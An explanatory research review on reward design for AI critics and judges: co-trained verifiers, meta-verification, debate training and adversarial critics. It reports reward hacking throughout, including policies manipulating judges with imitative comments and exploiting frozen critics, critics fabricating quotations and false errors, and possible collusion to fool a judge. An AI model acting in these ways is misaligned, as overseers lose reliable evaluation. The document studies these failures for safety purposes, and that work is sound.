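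"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons. The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer with the critique, and the rating fell substantially in 24 per cent of these cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of answers rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that it had flagged.

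The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs contractors had found in ordinary answers. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, although its comments were more precise. Searching over several critiques restored much of the coverage, but longer critiques also reported more bugs that did not exist.

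In another experiment, contractors chose between two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. An early critic did not significantly help them choose the right one. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that worked, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Training on planted bugs had not prepared it to find the faults in such heavily selected programs.

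### Rewarding right verdicts during co-training

*RL Tango* (2025) shows that a policy and critic can train together with separate rewards. The policy, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves mathematics problems in steps. The critic, based on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, labels each step and then the whole solution as correct or incorrect. The policy earns reward for a right final answer and for steps the critic labels correct. The critic earns nothing for approving steps; it gets 1 if its verdict on the whole solution is right, judged against the reference answer, plus a bonus for following the required format.

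The critic's verdicts still collapsed despite this separation. Most solutions were wrong early in training, and the critic soon called every solution incorrect. If 20 per cent of solutions are right, a critic that does this gets an average reward of 0.8 without reading any of them. Alice and Bob learned to accept everything in the verification game because of the same incentive, with the classes reversed.

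The researchers responded by giving more weight to verdicts on the rarer kind of solution. Each class receives a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so with 20 per cent right, a verdict on a right solution counts twice as much as one on a wrong solution. With weights $w_+$ for right solutions and $w_-$ for wrong ones, the critic does better to fail a solution when its chance $q$ of being right satisfies

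$$q < \frac{w_-}{w_+ + w_-}.$$

In this example the bar falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the critic is rewarded for passing some solutions that are probably wrong. If the policy improves until 80 per cent of its solutions are right, the bar rises to 2/3. The correction works against whichever constant verdict is currently easier, so it makes the critic more lenient when the policy's work is poor and stricter when it is good.

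After 200 updates, the policy trained with the critic averaged 46.1 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.0 per cent for a policy trained on final answers alone. On four kinds of task outside mathematics, the averages were 61.1 and 57.6 per cent. The paper's most striking claim is that accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled. Accuracy rose from 10 to 20 per cent on a set of 30 problems, which means the policy solved three more problems.

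The critic's step labels also became useful, although its reward doesn't depend on whether they are correct. The critic scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first error in a solution, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. But a critic can reach the right final verdict with wrong step labels, and those labels help determine the policy's reward. The researchers limited this risk by reducing the weight on step labels from 0.1 to 0.001 during training.

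If people labelled each step by hand, the critic could be rewarded directly for judging steps accurately, but hand labelling is slow. V and colleagues explain that many developers instead mark a step as right if a model can reach the correct final answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. These labels can be wrong, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a right step. If the policy itself makes the attempts, the critic's labels again depend on how well the policy does.

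### Checking the critic's reasons

Mathematical proofs are a harder case because they often have no final answer to compare. A critic might also correctly give a faulty proof a low grade but cite an error that does not exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors the critic reports are real. Training alternates between improving the critic and using it to improve the model that writes proofs.

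As proofs become harder to verify, the system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses more computation to verify them and turns the results into new training labels without human annotation. These labels don't depend on the proof writer's success, but the models that produce them may share its errors. The paper's reported results in competition mathematics are strong and show that the whole method produces good proofs, but they don't establish how accurate the automatic labels are on the hardest proofs.

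Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, write out a reward with meta-verification for critics that judge whether an image matches a request. A right verdict on a good image earns 1. A right verdict on a faulty image earns the score $m$ that the meta-verifier gives to the critic's explanation, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. If $m$ runs from 0 to 1 and $q$ is the chance that the image is good, a pass earns $q$ on average and a fail earns $(1-q)\,m$. Failing the image then earns more only if

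$$q < \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

A critic whose explanations score 0.5 on average therefore maximizes its reward by passing any image with more than a one-in-three chance of being good, the same threshold that weak critiquing produced under the outcome reward. The critic gains nothing from the policy's success, but the reward still makes it lenient when it can detect that something is wrong but can't explain it.

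Zhang and colleagues criticise this joint reward for another reason. The critic learns from its explanation only when its verdict is right, so a critic that often gets verdicts wrong gets little training in explaining faults. They got better results by treating verdicts and explanations as separate tasks with separate rewards. This should also return the threshold to 1/2, since a right verdict then earns the same reward whether the image is good or faulty.

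They also warn that a critic can learn to exploit a meta-verifier that is itself a model. Instead of using one, they have the critic draw a box around the faulty part of the image, and they calculate its reward from how closely the box overlaps a labelled one. On a benchmark of visual judgments, training raised one critic's score from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes and to 0.662 with written explanations. A second critic's score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and to 0.670 with explanations.

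The boxes therefore worked as well as written explanations and took about a fifth less training time. The evidence that boxes prevent reward hacking is weaker, because both versions followed nearly the same course and the written explanations led to no obvious reward hacking in 80 updates. The method also needs someone to label the faulty region in advance, and many faults, such as a missing object or a weak argument, have no natural box.

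*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the company Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests, using written rubrics. Its preferences supply the reward. During training, the developers also update the model as a critic with results from tasks that have verifiable answers, to improve its judgment of tasks that don't. This gives the critic an outside standard on the verifiable tasks, but if the training doesn't carry over well, the critic could become accurate on programs while remaining lenient towards essays.

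### Frozen and refreshed critics

A frozen critic cannot respond to any reward, but freezing can still fail badly as a substitute for reward separation, as an October 2026 experiment shows. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small model that generates text by gradually removing noise from a whole sequence at once. One of its tasks was Game24, in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24. A program checks the final answer.

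The critic is a value function that predicts from a half-finished answer whether the program will accept the result. The policy follows the gradient of this prediction, so it learns which small changes to the answer would raise the critic's score. With an ordinary scoring critic, a policy has to find such changes by trying different answers.

Before this training, the policy solved 44.0 per cent of the test problems. The next table shows its best and final accuracy, in per cent, with three versions of the critic.

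| Critic during the policy's training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3 | 0.5 |
| Only the final layers updated | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| The whole critic updated | 49.7 | 49.3 |

The frozen critic helped at first, but the policy then learned to exploit its errors. Between updates 250 and 1,500, the policy's true success on the training problems fell from 78 per cent to 0. Meanwhile, the critic's score rose from about 3 to more than 80 on a logarithmic scale, which means its predicted chance of success rose from about 95 per cent to near certainty. Han and colleagues report that a better-trained frozen critic did not prevent this.

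Refreshing the critic did prevent it. After each policy update, the program checked 32 new answers, and the critic's final layers trained on stored results from the last 512 updates, so the critic did not have to learn only from the latest answers. Every ten updates, the researchers measured the critic's discrimination on the newest results and gave it extra training if the AUC fell below 0.9.

This remedy depends on the program's checks. Dash and colleagues' self-judge had no such outside results and came to approve almost everything. Refreshing a critic on current outputs helps when the new labels come from ground truth.

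The collapse under the frozen critic was probably more severe than it would be with a critic that gives verdicts in words, because the policy could use the critic's gradient. Command R7B, for example, kept improving under a frozen outside judge. Han and colleagues also tested only a 105-million-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle, so their experiment shows that a policy can exploit a frozen critic completely, but not how quickly a larger language model would do so.

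A frozen critic can also hold the policy back even when the policy doesn't exploit it. *RL Tango* tested this on a task of listing the last letters of several words in order, where a program can label every step. With a frozen critic, the policy made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below a policy trained without a critic, because the critic's step labels were inaccurate. With a frozen policy, the critic soon stopped improving. Both did best when they trained together, with separate rewards and a known answer to every task.

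*Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that tests its reward on counterexamples before using it and accepts a repair only after rechecking the cases collected so far. The system then freezes the reward during use, which gives the policy a stable standard. Any problems found can become test cases for the next version. The tests cannot guard against a fault that none of the collected cases exposes.

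A developer who refreshes a critic also needs to keep the critic's own predictions out of its labels. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show what happens otherwise with another value function. They measured how well its forecasts $V$ matched their targets $\hat V$ with the explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)},$$

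which is 1 for a perfect fit. A common way to build the target mixes the observed result with the critic's earlier forecasts. With that target, the explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable. The critic had learned to predict its own forecasts. When the researchers used only the final result as the target, the measured fit was less impressive but training became more stable. A verdict critic could mislead its developers in the same way if they updated it on labels partly derived from its own verdicts.

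Qi and colleagues also gave the reference answer to their critic but not to the policy. On a small set of 1,460 problems, the critic's forecasts improved and the policy's training reward rose faster, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. Developers discard this kind of critic after training, so it can rely on the answer, but a critic that must later review work without a reference answer has to learn to judge without it.

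### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-known evidence that separate payment changes an inspector's behaviour comes from a study of human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a two-year randomised trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

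In the treatment group, the regulator's scheme assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements (back-checks). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. Auditors in the new scheme reported more truthfully and were much less likely to describe a polluting plant as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution. If the auditor is treated as the critic and the plant as the policy, changing the critic's reward made its verdicts more accurate, and the policy's behavior then improved.

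Each part of the scheme has a counterpart in training. Central payment separates the auditor's reward from the plant's approval, random assignment keeps a plant and an auditor from forming a relationship, and back-checks provide ground truth. The trial introduced all three together, so it doesn't show how well central payment would have worked alone. A fixed reward alone would give a critic no reason to check the policy's work. Back-checks would probably matter at least as much for a model as for an auditor, because a model has no professional reputation to protect.

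The evidence also applies imperfectly to language models because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Their false reports came mostly from a bad incentive, which a better one could correct. A language model may approve a faulty program because it cannot find the fault, and separating its reward from the policy's success does not give it that ability.

### Scarce labels and shared blind spots

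All these methods need some ground truth. Critique-RL and PROVE, for example, both require the correct answers to their training tasks. But ground truth is scarcest where developers most need a critic. If a test suite covers everything that matters about a program, running it is cheaper and more reliable than using a critic. A critic is more valuable for security reviews, research reports and long proofs, where a correct label may take an expert hours to produce or may not exist.

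Even simple labels can be wrong. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. A critic that correctly accepts one when the reference answer is the other would lose reward, so training would teach it to repeat the rule's mistake. Separating the critic's reward from the policy's success keeps that success from distorting the reward, but the critic still learns whatever standard the labels reflect.

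Planted errors reduce the need for labels, since the person who plants an error knows the right verdict in advance. They work best when they resemble the policy's own mistakes. When they do not, the critic may neglect some types of error, as CriticGPT did with rare ones. Developers may, however, label an unmodified program as sound when it contains a fault nobody noticed. A critic that finds the fault would then be penalised for a false alarm.

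Shared blind spots limit even a perfect reward. In the checking game, suppose that a check catches only a share $d$ of the faults in careless work. The same calculation as before then gives

$$s = \frac{0.1}{d}, \qquad c = \frac{0.3}{d}, \qquad s\,(1-cd) = \frac{0.07}{d}.$$

If checks catch half the faults, the critic has to check 60 per cent of the work instead of 30, and the share of work that is faulty but still passes doubles to 14 per cent. If checks catch fewer than 30 per cent of faults, the policy does better by being careless even when the critic checks everything.

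Planting errors that the critic can find does not help if the critic misses most of the policy's own errors. Suppose it catches every planted error but only 20 per cent of the policy's. With enough planted errors, the critic will check every item and have a perfect record on the planted errors. The policy will still earn 0.8 by being careless and 0.7 by taking care, so it will always be careless, and 80 per cent of its work will be faulty and pass.

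Using a critic from another developer, or one that solves the problem first, may reduce these blind spots. A developer can use both measures alongside separate rewards. To find out whether the measures work, the developer has to test the critic on faults in the current policy's work, using labels that come from neither model.

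## Paying the critic to find fault

A developer can also set the critic against the policy by giving it a reward of $1-r$ whenever the policy receives $r$. The critic then loses reward when it passes a faulty program, which removes the motive for leniency. But it gains just as much from rejecting a sound program as a faulty one, so it has a motive to make false accusations. If the critic's own verdict set $r$, its best strategy would be to reject every program. A third party therefore has to decide whether an accusation holds, either a judge that weighs the arguments or a validator that checks the facts.

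Critics report errors that don't exist even when no reward encourages it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewing model that rejected 17, a correct answer to a geometry problem. The reviewer cited a theorem about circles and argued that the number had to be smaller, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), people working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

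The harm false accusations do in training depends on the judge, because the policy's incentive to be right is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's gain from being right | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objections | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Objections, discerning judge | 85% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
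| Objections, gullible judge | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |

With the discerning judge, false accusations get some right answers rejected, but the policy's incentive to be right still nearly doubles. The scheme can therefore work with a dishonest critic, as long as the critic's objections get wrong answers rejected more often than right ones. The critic gets the most reward with the gullible judge, but the policy then has no incentive to be right.

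### Earlier games with a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. Early tests gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that short debates did not make judges more accurate on one set of reading questions. In a later test, human debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer.

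Later researchers trained models to play such games. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned debaters the wrong one half the time during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model alternated between a helpful prover, which wrote correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which wrote convincing wrong ones. Within the first few rounds, a small verifier was scoring the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover struggled to find wrong solutions that still convinced the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

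### Google DeepMind's debate training

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a test of debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward. The researchers trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both policy and critic. The policy solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and writes a critique. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is right. The share of verdicts that accept the answer is $r$. If six accept it, the policy earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

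The researchers used reference answers to measure the results, but not to train the debaters. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the reference answers.

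| Source of reward | Peak accuracy, per cent | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 | Held | Stable for much longer |
| Reference answers | 77.3 | Levelled off | – |

The correlation is the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy between the judge alone and the reference answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9 per cent chance that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their method treats several answers to one question as independent. They consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer without reference answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so cannot stop training at the right moment.

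Without a critic, the policy learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that imitated the judge or an opponent. Thirty per cent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 per cent of cases, and by 60 per cent of the way through, in almost all. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the game, the policy still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

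Slower learning may explain part of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. A run without a critic, slowed by the same amount, would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Debate again kept the judge's verdicts more accurate than training without a critic did, and it worked better still when the policy could reply to the critique. With this reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the normal judge, where adding a reply had not helped.

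Adding a critic does not always help, even before any training against the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic problems. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, by 7 to 16 points for three of five model pairings and did nothing for the other two. One condition for a benefit was that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These critics were free to agree with the solution. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which describes the same experiments, reports no benefit from rebuttals.

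### Shared weights with opposed rewards

Sharing weights with the policy does not by itself determine whether a critic is lenient. The policy and critic in the DeepMind experiment shared all their weights, as the author and judge did in the Cohere run that ended in always-yes collapse, but the DeepMind critic became harsher. It often confirmed that a solution was correct early in training, and rarely did by the end. Its usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction. Critics prompted to attack the solution learned the same behaviour.

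In the run where policy and critic both receive $r$, full approval raises their total reward from 0 to 2. In the run where the policy receives $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$, the total is always 1, apart from penalties for length and format. The second reward rules out collusion in the earlier sense, which requires both sides to gain.

This protection depends on both sides trying to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, and argue that training should start before models reach that point. Opposed rewards also do not remove blind spots that both sides share.

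The DeepMind critic did have some knowledge that it could not use to earn reward. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only the critic, using reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

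### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. When the critic nearly always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn close to zero, so the policy has little to learn from.

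The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded them. The critic could still reason at any length in private. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge. But the limits also make it harder for the critic to explain a subtle error.

Even with limits, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, as well as pointing out real faults like skipped steps. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem.

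Wells and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with a similar design. Their policy also became more accurate, but their critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. The policy could still improve because its incentive depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, the policy still has a reason to be correct.

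Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to the models and problems. Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems and judge the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiments used more capable models and harder problems, on which both policy and critic had room to improve. This explanation is plausible, because a critic that sees few wrong solutions can raise its reward mainly by attacking correct ones.

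Easy problems cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also dominated on hard problems until the researchers imposed a word limit on its critiques. Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which give the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. DeepMind's basic version has the same two features, so the word limit may have mattered as much as the choice of problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, still describes exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

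Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little in itself. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue a case whatever the facts, and they discard it after training, so only the policy's first answer has to be good. One of the experiments supports this view. With the weakened judge, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The policy soon ignored its instruction because solving the problem earned more reward. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the policy reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

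This argument does not cover a developer who wants to keep the critic as a reviewer. If the critic almost never concedes, its objections give users little information, as do the approvals of a critic that passes everything.

### Accusations that a validator can check

A critic has less to gain from rhetoric if it must supply evidence that someone can test. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts it as valid only if a verifier upholds the witness. For the meeting-room program, the witness could be one meeting that ends at ten and another that starts at ten. Anyone can run the program on them and see whether it requires two rooms instead of one.

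Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, turned this idea into a training method, which they first released in November 2025. The critic reads the policy's output and names one fact or test on which it expects the output to fail. An outside validator checks that point alone. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0, and otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. Let $R(c)$ be 1 if the output meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. An output is right only if it meets every requirement, and

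$$\prod_{c} R(c) = \min_{c} R(c),$$

so checking the requirement most likely to fail can replace checking them all, provided that the critic picks it. If the critic finds a real fault in a share $h$ of faulty outputs and the validator makes no mistakes, a right output always earns 1 and a faulty one earns $1-h$ on average. The policy's gain from being right is then $h$, and false accusations do not reduce it.

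Wu and colleagues first tested RLAC on short biographies, using a validator that compared facts with Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 per cent and needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for RLAC. Training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3 per cent. The test set covered only 50 people.

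With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tried a frozen critic and a validator that gave random verdicts.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training with the random validator left the policy slightly worse than the untrained one, so opposed rewards don't help without a reliable third party. The comparison between frozen and trained critics is less clear. Wu and colleagues count the result with the frozen critic as evasion, because the policy put fewer facts in its biographies. But those biographies also had the fewest errors, and some readers would prefer them.

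On programming problems, the frozen critic did become less effective against the policy. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39. The policy solved 92.1 per cent of the HumanEval benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3 per cent with the trained one, a difference of about two problems out of 164. Across all the programming benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6, while ordinary training on test results raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, and the ordinary method ran 7.86 million.

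### When no fault remains

The critic in RLAC has to name a suspected fault in every output, so it makes more false accusations as the policy improves. By the sixteenth round of training on biographies, about 60 per cent of the facts that the trained critic flagged as wrong were correct. A good validator protects the policy from these accusations, but if the policy made no errors, every accusation would earn zero and the critic would learn nothing more. Planting errors in some outputs could keep real faults in the critic's training data.

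Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) faced this limit in *Escaping the Verifier*, in a game with no validator. They trained one model as both policy and critic on questions with expert answers. At first, the critic read a single answer and predicted whether the expert or the policy had written it. The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction, and the policy received 1 when the critic attributed its answer to the expert. Once the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, no critic can be right more than half the time, so the policy's reward is random and its updates are noise.

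Cai and colleagues replaced this with a relativistic critic, which sees the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question side by side and can declare a tie. Picking the expert's answer earns the critic 1, and a tie earns it $\tau_{\text{crit}}$. If it is right about the expert with probability $p$, it does better to declare a tie whenever

$$p < \tau_{\text{crit}}.$$

Of the values tried for the critic's reward for a tie, 0.55 worked best, so the critic maximises its reward by choosing only when it is more than 55 per cent sure. The policy also gets a fixed reward for a tie, for which 0.6 was the best value tried, so two equally good answers no longer produce random rewards. Both rewards are above the 0.5 that each side would average if the critic guessed. A tie therefore gives the policy and critic a small joint gain, but the critic loses reward if it declares a tie when it can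 recognise the expert.

On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in this way reached 41.3 per cent accuracy. It reached 38.6 without the tie option and 36.9 with a critic that was given one answer at a time. Using separate models for policy and critic gave 39.4, so sharing weights did not visibly reduce accuracy, though each figure has a standard deviation of about two points. Accuracy fell furthest, to 35.4, when the critic was no longer trained on the policy's earlier answers. The policy then cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

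Allowing ties does not help in every game. Kenton and colleagues allowed them in some preliminary debates, and the results were no better than without a critic. Their judge had no expert answer for comparison.

The relativistic critic also has a weakness, because it earns reward for finding the expert's answer even when the policy's is better. It could learn to recognise the expert's style and reject an answer that has no fault. This matters most for work such as poetry, where many answers can be good. When Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poems, GPT-5 preferred its poems to the expert's 25.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for the best alternative method. But the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated during training, and the researchers could not say whether this came from real differences of taste or from instability in the game between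 the two.
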